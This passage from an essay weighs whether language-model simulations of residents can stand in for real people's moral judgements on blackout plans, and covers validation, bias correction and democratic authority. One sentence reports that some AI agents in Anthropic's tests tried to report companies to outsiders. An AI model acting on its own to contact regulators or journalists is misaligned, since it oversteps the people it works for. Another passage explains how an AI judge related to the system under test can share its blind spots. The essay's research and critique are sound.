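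The choice of language model probably matters less. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation was only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any of these, so it could have contributed to Park and colleagues' results. For the grid company, the topic of the interviews will probably matter more than their length. Two hours on residents' childhoods and careers might reveal less about how they would judge a blackout than ten minutes on how they coped with the last one.

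### The Moral Machine across countries

A grid company that operates in several countries also needs to know whether a simulation reflects the differences between those countries. The Moral Machine is the largest set of human judgements for this purpose. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million choices by visitors from 233 countries and territories. The visitors were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

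Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is largely Latin American. The preference for sparing young people over old people was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

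*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put 50,000 dilemmas of the same kind to each of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. All four models are now obsolete. Most of the models shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives. But unlike the human participants, PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save fewer people, and Llama 2 preferred passengers to pedestrians. Most of the models also slightly favoured less fit characters over athletes and exaggerated some preferences they shared with people, as the models in the large-scale 2025 repeat did. GPT-4, for example, had a stronger preference than people for sparing those who obeyed the law.

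PaLM 2's preference for saving smaller groups may have come from a mistake rather than a moral value. When asked to explain these choices, it often answered that fewer people would die, although more would. A company that saw only the choices might conclude that the model represented an unusual moral view.

The 2025 repeat also found that bigger open-weight models were generally closer to people than smaller ones, but updating a model did not consistently bring it closer. Both studies compared models with worldwide human preferences, which do not describe any particular country. A model could match the worldwide preference for sparing the young and still favour the young more than people in Japan do and less than people in much of Latin America do.

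Writing the prompt in the local language can change a model's answers without necessarily making them more like those of the language's speakers. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin et al., 2024) tested 19 models on Moral Machine dilemmas in more than 100 languages and found that how closely the models matched people varied considerably between languages. Suppose the preference for sparing the young is 0.3 among Japanese speakers. If a model scores 0.6 in English and 0.7 in Japanese, translating the prompt has moved it further from Japanese speakers. To find out whether translation helps, the company would need to compare the model's answers in both languages with answers from the same Japanese residents.

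Describing a person in the prompt can exaggerate differences between groups. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim et al., 2025) gave models personas with different social and political characteristics. On important choices, the models' decisions varied more between personas than people's do, and political identity had the most influence. Pew found similarly exaggerated differences between groups in its opinion polls.

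### Why simulated groups go wrong

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for educated and well-off people. Researchers often attribute such differences to training data that underrepresents some groups. Peng and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but their experiment does not test it.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that training data is only part of the cause. Some groups were less consistent when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, and consistency differed by 3.5 percentage points between levels of education and 3.9 points between levels of income. A simulation will be less accurate for people whose answers are less stable, even if the model was trained on plenty of text by people like them. Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt also reduced the accuracy gap between levels of education without changing the training data, so the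 model could apparently represent less educated people better when it was given more than their demographics.

Another proposed cause is the training that makes models agreeable and cautious. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study matched people less well when one answer was more socially acceptable, and they tended to give that answer. This fits the explanation, but the tendency could also come from the internet text or from hidden instructions to the model. Cheung and colleagues provide better evidence that such training can change moral answers. They compared versions of Llama and found that only the chatbot strongly preferred inaction, although they did not test differences between groups. The effect on politics also varies. On 92 questions related to ideology, Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's demographic personas leaned left by only 0.03 standard deviations.

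Personas can also produce an outsider's idea of a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that this happens because people seldom state their age, race and income when they write, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders describing it. They also argue that training a model to predict likely text favours a group's typical views over its unusual ones. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found evidence of both problems.

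The most direct test is to change one fact about a persona and nothing else. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this and found that models reacted to every demographic field they received, producing some differences with no support in human data. For example, a resident's religion may change a model's answer about a power cut simply because the prompt mentions it.

Richer information about each person can counteract this. Park and colleagues compared simulated answers with the real person's answers and with those of a simulation given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a short self-description agreed with the demographic simulation 15.6 percentage points more than with the person. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 3.6 points more than with the demographic simulation.

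## How can simulated judgements be checked and corrected with a small human sample?

The grid company has to ask some real residents to find out whether its simulated ones resemble them. A few hundred answers are enough for a useful check, and the company can also use them to correct the simulation's averages. Before comparing real and simulated answers, it needs to know how much agreement to expect, because people disagree with one another and sometimes answer the same question differently a second time.

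### The human ceiling

Those disagreements set the human ceiling, the best agreement anyone could expect from a simulation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured both kinds by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw facts such as the years of life each patient would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed responses from 52 people, who judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in varying order.

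On three of the six pairs, nearly everyone agreed and nearly everyone stuck to their answer. The other three divided people:

| Contested pair | Choices that went to the more popular patient | How often people gave their own more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The last column is higher than the chance that the same person gives the same answer twice. Someone who picks patient A 86 per cent of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average across people is higher, at about 80 per cent, because some never wavered and others chose almost at random.

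The ceiling therefore depends on what information the simulation has about each person. A digital twin that always gave the person's usual answer would be right 86 to 88 per cent of the time on these pairs. A model with no information about the person can do no better than always give the majority's answer, which would be right 53 to 72 per cent of the time. A vendor's generic simulation that matches individual residents on 70 per cent of contested blackouts may be about as good as a generic simulation can be, whereas a twin with the same score would have a lot of room to improve.

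Population averages are steadier than individual answers because people who switch from A to B tend to be offset by others who switch from B to A. How closely a simulation can be expected to match a measured average depends mostly on the size of the human sample. If residents are evenly split on a plan, two random samples of 50 can easily differ by 10 percentage points, so a simulation that is 8 points away from one sample could still match the whole population exactly.

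Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that people wavered because they were rushing. On the contested pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, and people wavered more when the two patients were close on the facts the person deciding cared about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, followed 404 people over at least three sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

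People can also change their minds for a reason. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants reversed their view on whether a patient's dependants should count when asked to explain it. Averaging removes most random wavering but not these changes of mind. If residents judge a blackout differently after thinking about who relies on the power, the company has to decide whether to forecast their first answers or their considered ones, and collect human answers of the same kind.

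### Consistent answers can be wrong

A simulation can be as consistent as people without being accurate. Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested the two separately, using a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat. They ran the survey in three weekly waves with human participants and generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, according to *Consistently Wrong* on a German research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026).

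When a model wrote a whole batch of respondents from one prompt, the results passed 59 per cent of the consistency checks between waves. When it first created a varied set of personas and then expanded that set into a larger sample, the results passed 86 per cent, close to the human samples' 87 per cent. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. The second procedure made the simulation much more reliable but did far less to improve its validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure.

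This was a consumer survey, and agreement might be higher or lower for moral questions. But the same cause of the gap applies to both, because a model with a fixed but mistaken picture of residents will repeat the same mistake every week. SEED-SET's steady scores under reworded prompts are also evidence of reliability only. The company should still run its simulation twice before paying any residents, because a model that contradicts itself can't match them.

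### A check in five steps

The company should first write down the decision that the numbers will inform. Suppose it will launch the system only if residents would call at most 35 per cent of its allocations unacceptable. This threshold helps determine how large an error the company can tolerate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stopping rule: if the model's bias is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, no number of simulated answers would make the model suitable. If the company needs to distinguish 35 per cent from 40, it cannot use the raw answers of a model that is off by 11 percentage points.

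It then draws cases at random from all those the decision covers, which are the system's responses to the shortages the city is likely to have. If the staff chose a set of vivid dilemmas instead, the results would only show how well the model does on dilemmas of that kind. Hullman and colleagues explain that random sampling from a defined set also deals with memorisation, because the sample will contain about the same proportion of cases the model has seen before as the full set does.

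There is no standard number of cases. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) says the number depends on, among other things, how much the answers vary and which subgroup and quantity the researcher wants to estimate. With 200 residents, the margin of error on a percentage is about 7 points either way. If 20 of them live in the two outlying districts, the margin for those districts is about 22 points. The company should therefore survey extra people there and give each respondent from those districts less weight in the citywide figure.

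The third step is to collect the human answers. Residents should see the same wording and information as the model, but not the model's verdict. The company should ask some of them the same questions again two weeks later to measure the ceiling. It should also set aside some of the answers until the end. If it tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best matches residents, some of that match is luck, so it needs answers it didn't use to choose the prompt to measure how accurate that prompt is.

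The next step is to compare the simulated answers with the human ones, measuring the size and direction of the errors in points on the scale, the spread of the answers, and the errors within each group of residents and each kind of case. A correlation can't replace these measures, and Wu and Dreher put more weight on absolute levels and on contrasts between conditions than on correlation. The group errors matter because, as Pew's polls showed, a simulation can be much less accurate for some groups than for others.

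Errors that differ between kinds of case can ruin a comparison even when the overall figure is perfect:

| Allocation | Residents who object | Simulated residents who object |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's district keeps power | 30% | 20% |
| Hospital's district loses power | 50% | 60% |
| Average, if the two are equally common | 40% | 40% |

Here the simulation doubles the apparent importance of the hospital, from 20 points to 40. High accuracy does not prevent this kind of error. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but 95 per cent confidence intervals based on those labels contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

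The last step is to apply the decision rule to both the human and the simulated figures and check whether they lead to different decisions. If residents object to 5 per cent of allocations and the model predicts 16, the 11-point error is harmless because both figures are under the limit. The same error is serious if residents object to 42 per cent and the model predicts 31, because only the model's figure is under the limit.

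### Do people and simulations rank systems alike?

An early study of chatbots is a good model for checking simulated judgements used to choose between systems. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could use simulated feedback to choose between methods of training a chatbot. They trained models on simulated preferences and had simulated judges score them. They then trained models with the same methods on human preferences, had people score those, and compared the two rankings. Across eleven systems, including some existing ones such as GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98.

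The scores themselves matched less well. Each is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the system's answer to that of an older OpenAI model:

| System | Simulated judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA 7B trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| LLaMA 7B without further training | 11.3% | 6.5% |

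A developer who wanted only to beat the older model would have rejected the PPO system based on the simulated score but accepted it based on the human score. Simulated and human judges also disagreed about whether PPO was better than ChatGPT. The correlation was high partly because almost any judge can tell GPT-4 from an untrained LLaMA 7B. The grid company should therefore include close competitors in its test, because those are the systems it will struggle to choose between.

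Dubois and colleagues also found that the simulated judge that agrees most often with people isn't always the best substitute for them. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 per cent). But when the researchers trained models on human feedback, the training helped only up to a point, after which people began to like the answers less. When they used the single GPT-4 prompt instead, the scores showed no such decline, so a developer would have trained for too long.

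The researchers reproduced the decline by using 13 different simulated judges and reversing a quarter of their answers at random. This noisier feedback agreed with people less often on individual comparisons but better predicted what human feedback would do. The models are long obsolete and most of the questions were not moral ones, but the lesson about testing still applies. If the company plans to train its system on simulated residents' preferences, it should check the trained system with real residents, not only the preferences.

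### Correcting an average

If the check shows that the simulation is biased but still informative, the company can use prediction-powered inference to combine a small number of human answers with a large number of simulated ones. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the logic of this method to the difference estimator, a much older technique in survey research.

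In this example, the company draws 200 cases at random and shows each to a different randomly chosen resident. The model judges the same cases:

| | Model: unacceptable | Model: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident: unacceptable | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Resident: acceptable | 6% | 52% | 58% |
| Total | 31% | 69% | 100% |

The model also judges 10,000 other cases from the same set and calls 30 per cent of them unacceptable. This uncorrected figure has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of only about 0.5 points, but it is probably about 11 points too low. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes measuring a model's accuracy as a number of people. By a rough calculation, the 10,000 uncorrected answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 20 residents, which would also typically miss by 11 points.

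The corrected estimate is

estimate = H + w × (S_other − S_rated),

where H is the human average, S_rated is the simulated average on the cases that people also rated, S_other is the simulated average on the other cases, and w is a weight that the company chooses. The bracket estimates the luck of the draw. The model objects to 31 per cent of the 200 cases but only 30 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly worse than usual. The formula therefore moves the human average down a little.

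The model's overall bias cancels out because it shifts both simulated averages equally. If the model were 11 points too lenient on every kind of case, the bracket would not change. With random sampling, S_other and S_rated have the same expected value, so the bracket is zero on average and the estimate is centred on the true human figure for any fixed w.

With w = 1, the estimate is 42 + (30 − 31) = 41 per cent. This equals 30 + (42 − 31), the simulated average plus the simulation's average error, as shown by the residents' answers.

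The benefit is a smaller standard error. For n human-rated cases and N others, the variance of the estimate is

[ Var(H) − 2w Cov(H, S) + w² Var(S) ] / n + w² Var(S) / N,

where the variances and the covariance describe individual answers. For yes-or-no answers, Var(H) is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244, Var(S) is 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214, and Cov(H, S) is 0.25 − 0.42 × 0.31 = 0.120. The weight that makes the variance smallest is

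w = Cov(H, S) / [ Var(S) × (1 + n/N) ],

which is about 0.55 here. The results are:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 42% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| w = 1 | 41% | 3.3 points | about 219 |
| w = 0.55 | 41.5% | 3.0 points | about 274 |

The best weight gives the company the precision of about 74 extra answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 35.6 to 47.3 per cent, compared with 35.2 to 48.8 per cent for people alone. Both intervals are entirely above the 35 per cent limit, so the company should not launch the system. The model's uncorrected estimate of 30 per cent is below the limit and would have led the company to launch it.

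### How much does the correction save in practice?

The gain depends on how well the model predicts which cases people will object to. When the company has many more simulated answers than human ones,

equivalent number of human answers ≈ n / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers to the same cases. It is 0.52 in the example. If someone shuffled the simulated answers among the 200 cases, the model would still object to 31 per cent of them, but the correlation would fall to about zero and the simulated answers would add nothing. Matching the human average is therefore neither enough for a saving nor necessary for one.

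Real simulations have usually been less informative than this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and added one on political attitudes, where a person's party was directly relevant. The digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Reducing the number of human answers needed by even a tenth requires a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) between simulated and human answers. Newer models and more information about each person did not reliably reduce the number needed.

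The choice of w matters a lot when the correlation is low. If the correlation were 0.26, half as high as in the grid example, and the other figures were unchanged, the best weight would give 200 human answers the precision of about 214. Setting w = 1 would give them the precision of only about 142, because the simulated answers would add more noise than they removed. A well-chosen weight avoids this loss in large samples, but with few human answers the company can only estimate the weight roughly and may see no gain.

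*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) reports the closest test on moral questions. It treats human answers as the gold standard and model answers as potentially useful extra information. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. When estimating averages, conventional machine-learning predictors increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 per cent, and language models increased it by less. Gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health.

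The example's 37 per cent gain is therefore optimistic. A company with answers from 200 residents might more realistically expect the simulation to be worth another 10 to 25 answers.

### Grave cases, chosen cases and related judges

The company can learn little about rare disasters from a random sample. If one allocation in 500 blacks out the hospital, a sample of 200 has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such case. Even if 200 random cases contained no bad disagreements between the residents' judgements and the model's, the true rate of bad disagreements could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 150 in 10,000 cases.

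The company can fix this by deliberately sampling more grave cases. It might have residents rate 100 hospital blackouts and 100 ordinary allocations, then calculate

overall average = 0.002 × average for hospital blackouts + 0.998 × average for ordinary cases.

The correction is still valid if the company knows how likely each case was to enter the sample and weights the answers accordingly. The company should also report the hospital figure separately, because an error there would barely change the overall average but could determine the outcome of a risk assessment.

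Cases chosen by a search need a separate check. The model in the example is too lenient overall, objecting to 31 per cent of cases when residents object to 42 per cent. But residents object to only 81 per cent (25 ÷ 31) of the cases the model objects to, so the model is too harsh there by 19 points. A search for allocations the model objects to will collect these cases, and adding the overall correction of 11 points would move the model's figure in the wrong direction. SEED-SET chooses each new test based on earlier answers, so its cases are not a random sample. The company could have residents rate a random selection of the cases the search found, and keep a separate random sample of all cases for the overall figure.

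Another problem is that if the system under test is a language model related to the judge, both may have learned to overlook the same thing, such as a broken promise to give a day's warning. The judge would then approve the choices that most need criticism. Wu and Dreher's results give indirect evidence that models share moral errors. Their five models came from four developers, yet all five inferred a wish to help where people did not. Across the study, the models' ratings averaged 1.13 points too high for the wish to help and 1.07 points too low for hostility. If a company had used these five models as a panel, their agreement would have seemed to confirm their mistaken ratings.

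Using different judges can still expose some errors. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, had language models judge how human various simulated chatbot users sounded. Changing the judge changed the scores and sometimes the order of closely matched simulations. The researchers also had judges compare human text with human text, which helps show how a judge would score a perfect imitation. The grid company could do the same by mixing real residents' answers with the simulated ones.

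Only human answers can reveal an error that every available judge shares, and that error must be estimated separately for each system. Suppose a simulated judge understates residents' objections to a company's own system by 8 points but measures objections to a rival's system correctly. If the company pools human answers, half about each system, it will find an average error of 4 points and add 4 to both figures. Its own system will still look 8 points better relative to the rival's than it should.

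### Does checking make the simulation pointless?

If the company has to ask people before it can believe the model, it might seem simpler to ask people and not use the model. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Dillion and colleagues, supplies the main premise of this objection. When a model gives a surprising verdict on a new case, nobody can tell without asking people whether they would agree with it or whether the model has reacted to some detail that people would ignore. Harding and colleagues still accept that a model's answer can be weak evidence of what people think, and that models might help researchers develop hypotheses.

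They are right about the single surprising case, but a random check can support a conclusion about a whole set of cases, most of which no person has rated. A factory that tests 200 fuses at random from a batch of 10,000 can estimate how many of the rest are faulty, though not which ones. In the same way, the company can use 200 residents' answers to estimate how far off the model is, on average, over the other 10,000 cases.

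The objection is still strong for a single average. The correction in the example was worth 74 human answers, or $370 at $5 an answer, which might not cover the extra work. A more typical gain would be worth $50 to $125. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to measure the model's bias would be just as happy to use those answers alone. In this example they would be, because both methods lead to the same decision.

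The simulation is more useful for choosing which cases to show people than for estimating the average, where its answers were equivalent to only 74 extra people. Suppose the company wants 100 allocations that residents reject, so that its engineers can study what went wrong. With random cases, it would need about 238 human answers, because residents object to 42 per cent. With cases that the model has already marked as unacceptable, it would need about 124, a reduction of nearly half. However, the model accepts 17 of every 42 cases that residents reject, so the company should also show residents some of the allocations that the model accepts.

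The objection is strongest for people who are hard to reach. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) points out that simulating such groups is attractive because human data on them is scarce, but this scarcity also makes it hardest to tell whether the simulation is right. If only thirty people in the city depend on home dialysis, checking a simulation of them would mean asking most of them, so the company should ask them all instead.

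Harding and colleagues also argue that better models will not remove the need for people, because moral views change. A model's training data comes from a past period, and opinion can move quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. Views about the grid could shift in a week if a blackout killed someone. The company would have to repeat the check after such an event and whenever it changed the model or the grid system. Between checks, it could collect 20 new ratings a month. A year's 240 ratings would be enough to detect a lasting change of about 10 points in how often residents object, but one month's 20 would be too few to detect a sudden one.

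## Would an accurate simulation have the authority of the people it simulates?

Suppose the grid company's simulation never made a mistake, so the company could skip these checks. For any plan and any resident, the simulation returns the rating that the resident would give today. The company runs the plan that always cuts power to the two outlying districts through it, and learns that a tenth of residents would find the plan intolerable.

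Whether the company still has a reason to ask residents depends on what it wants from them. Their answers are evidence of what they think. They can also be a source of moral insight, if someone points out a problem the company has overlooked. Answering can also give residents a say, meaning some control over a decision that affects them. The perfect simulation provides the evidence by definition, but whether it can also provide moral insight or give residents a say needs separate arguments.

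Medical ethics has a similar division. When an adult patient cannot decide for themselves, doctors in many countries ask what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the decision should follow the answer. An accurate simulation answers the question but does not establish that the decision should follow that answer.

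### Forecasting a vote and holding one

Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A poll can only measure opinions that already exist, and many residents may have had none before the company asked. A forecaster does not need to talk to anyone. Many experts think they can predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating, and pollsters already rely on models to adjust unrepresentative samples.

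But even an election forecast that predicted every ballot correctly would not put anyone in office, because voters do that by casting ballots.

An ordinary survey doesn't give people the power to decide either. If the company could have ignored the 200 ratings it would have collected, residents had very little say, and a perfect simulation would take little away. Residents would lose much more if the company had promised to drop any plan that most people in a district reject, because each answer would then have counted towards a veto.

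### What people can do and a forecast cannot

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed sixteen proposals to replace human participants with AI, three of them commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome practical obstacles such as invented facts and out-of-date attitudes. Participation is also supposed to make developers respond to people's interests, which they call representation, and to give those people power, which they call inclusion. They argue that replacing people with models would still provide only weak representation and no inclusion.

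People who take part can withhold their data, drop out, object and resist. They can also report wrongdoing to a regulator or a journalist. In Anthropic's tests, some AI agents have tried to report companies, but a simulated resident who only fills in a questionnaire cannot.

Suppose Ana lives in an outlying district and the simulation correctly predicts that she would object to the plan. The company now knows about her objection but doesn't have to reply to it. Ana doesn't know that anyone has considered her view, so she can't explain it, withdraw it or complain that the company ignored it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government cannot meet a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls the practice "technocratic ventriloquism".

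A more accurate simulation could even make Ana worse off. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that a simulation of immigrants could help one government design better services and help another find the most effective way to exclude them. The grid company could use its simulation to find the districts that would tolerate the most blackouts before complaining. A better forecast of residents' reactions gives the company more power over them, without giving them the power over the company that they would have if they had a say.

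Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, also set accuracy aside when they ask whether models could vote on people's behalf. They object that such systems extrapolate from an initial survey and treat people's preferences as fixed. A company could fix this by updating the simulation, but Lazar and Manuali also value the process of people changing their minds by dealing with those who disagree. Ana might accept more blackouts after talking to a nurse from the hospital, and the nurse might see why Ana's district shouldn't bear all of them. A simulation could predict both changes without Ana and the nurse ever talking to each other.

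Lazar and Manuali's other main objection is that people who lose a vote can see how the count produced the result, which gives them a reason to accept it, but nobody can inspect a language model's reasoning in this way. This objection is weaker if the simulation is known to be accurate, because an auditor could compare a random sample of its forecasts with real answers. The losers would still have to trust the auditor, though, and a show of hands is easier to understand. Lazar and Manuali add that these democratic values matter much more when a state uses coercive power than when a developer sets conversational rules for a chatbot. Cutting off people's electricity seems closer to state coercion.

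People can also raise a consideration that nobody had listed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that participants in surveys about who should receive a donated kidney named relevant features the researchers had overlooked. A simulation that returned only ratings would miss such points. One that also predicted residents' comments would include them, and a good point about dialysis patients is just as good when a model generates it. This is therefore a weak argument against a perfect simulation, which could fill much of the second role. It is a stronger argument against real simulations, because residents know things that nobody has written down, such as which neighbour keeps insulin in the fridge.

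### When nobody would otherwise ask

A defender of simulation can reply that this comparison makes real consultation look better than it often is. The company's actual alternative may be an evening meeting with thirty people, most of them retired homeowners from the city centre. Shift workers from the outlying districts would have no influence there, but a simulation could at least show the company their likely objections.

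Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried something like this at a three-day assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates were all student volunteers, so university staff and local businesses were not represented. A language model used the discussion in each small group to invent three absent stakeholders and write objections they might raise. Several of these characters were small-business owners worried about cost. The groups discussed their concerns, and the final list of questions for an expert panel included some about affordability for small businesses. Delegates generally found the tool useful, although some thought its suggested questions were too general. One warned that it could stifle diverse voices by acting as a poor substitute for them.

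This is good evidence that simulated stakeholders can change what a group talks about, but not that they raised the right points, because no real business owner checked those points. The tool also didn't replace anyone, since the assembly would have met without business owners anyway. Similarly, the company wouldn't replace anyone by reading out simulated objections at its evening meeting, but it would if it cancelled the meeting and used the simulation instead.

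The reply is also weaker when the company itself is the reason people weren't asked. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation would be slower, more expensive or more resistant. The company could reach shift workers by holding a second meeting at noon and paying them to attend. Agnew and colleagues accept that some people may not want to take part, but think developers should ask before assuming so.

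Some people cannot be asked what they want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a language model on a patient's own data to predict what treatment the patient would have wanted. An early prototype by another team, using somewhat different methods, was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. The prediction does not displace the patient's own decision, because the patient can no longer make one. Even so, critics of an earlier proposal objected that predicting a patient's wishes from the choices of similar people would fail to respect the patient, however accurate the prediction was.

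Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that people, while still well, could read the model's predictions and approve or correct them. The company could likewise show Ana her simulated answer and count it only if she agreed. Her agreement would give the answer some authority, but the company would have to contact every resident it wanted to count, and some would probably click "agree" without reading.

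### Who makes the final evaluation?

A simulation can also inform a moral decision without replacing anyone's vote. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) simulated a nursing home where residents with dementia wear a smart watch that gives directions when they get lost. The designers had to decide how many times the watch should try to guide a resident before it calls a nurse. Residents with dementia may be unable to give a considered answer, and testing prototypes on them can cause distress. Schicktanz and colleagues add that studies of other stakeholders often have small samples and reflect individual perspectives.

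Their simulated residents followed rules for walking and getting lost and were not language models. Their error rates came from observations of eight people with dementia. The researchers scored different settings of the watch for safety and for how much time nurses had left for other care. At first they counted all the time a resident was disoriented as unsafe, even with a nurse alongside. By that definition, calling a nurse immediately was less safe than waiting for five failed prompts. The researchers saw that this made no sense and changed the definition to count only disoriented time without a nurse. Calling immediately then came out safer, but it left nurses with less time for everyone else.

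The simulation exposed a bad definition and a conflict between two values, but it couldn't determine how much wandering is acceptable in order to free an hour of a nurse's time. Schicktanz and colleagues hold that people must make this final evaluation, and that simulation should complement participation rather than replace it.

For the grid, a final evaluation by humans is necessary but not enough. If a manager reads the simulated ratings and approves the plan alone, a human has made the decision, but residents still have no say. Luo and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the simulation, and to have a formal chance to contest the results. They also want the official record to name who made each important choice, so that the company can't blame the software.

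### Popular judgement and considered judgement

The opposite challenge is that the company shouldn't want to match residents' current judgements. Residents may not know that the hospital has its own generators, or may favour whichever plan keeps their own lights on. Thoma notes that people's moral judgements can be especially unreliable in situations they have never deliberated about, and few residents have deliberated about backup power. A perfectly accurate simulation would reproduce their ignorance and bias.

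Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who held that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They argue that their approach doesn't impose an outside standard, because most people already agree that ignorance, confusion and bias make moral judgements worse. Giubilini and Savulescu's *The artificial moral advisor* describes a related system that would be impartial and consistent but also take into account the user's own principles.

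Another alternative is to rely on experts. Engineers know how long the hospital's generators last, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much hardship the outlying districts should bear for the hospital's sake. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, hospital ethics committees often lack time, can fall into groupthink and may not share the values of the community that pays for the hospital.

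The company could instead apply a moral theory. A theory based on maximising total benefit might support cutting the same two districts every time, while one based on equal treatment would support rotation. The company would then have to justify its choice of theory, which is no easier than justifying its choice of plan.

Informed judgement looks like the best source of moral insight, but using it has less claim to count as giving residents a say. Elections count the votes of uninformed people, and a government could not replace those votes with the ones it thinks the same people would have cast if they were better informed. If the company told Ana that she would accept the blackouts if only she understood them, it would be overruling her while claiming to speak for her. It could avoid this by giving her the information and then asking her.

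### Why considered judgement is harder to forecast

The company can check a forecast of what residents think now by asking them. It can also check part of a forecast about informed judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving people different amounts of information and measuring the effect. For example, the company could tell a random half of its sample that the hospital's generators last for eight hours. If 60 per cent of the informed half would accept cutting power to the hospital's district, compared with 45 per cent of the others, the information raised acceptance by about 15 points, and the simulation should show the same increase.

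Bias is harder to remove because the company has no group of impartial residents for comparison. It could hide the names of the districts, but residents might recognise their own district from the description. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also admit that it can be hard to tell confusion from a sensible response to context.

Discussion adds further difficulties, as Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found when they simulated a real event. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They received information and then deliberated for three days. Jang and colleagues used survey records of real people to create 498 simulated citizens with each of six models. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. This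 table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side, for the panel and two of the models:

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

After the information stage, both models were within about four points of the panel, so a company that stopped checking there would have trusted them. But discussion then moved both models by about 18 points, while the panel hardly moved. All six models ended with a majority against resuming construction.

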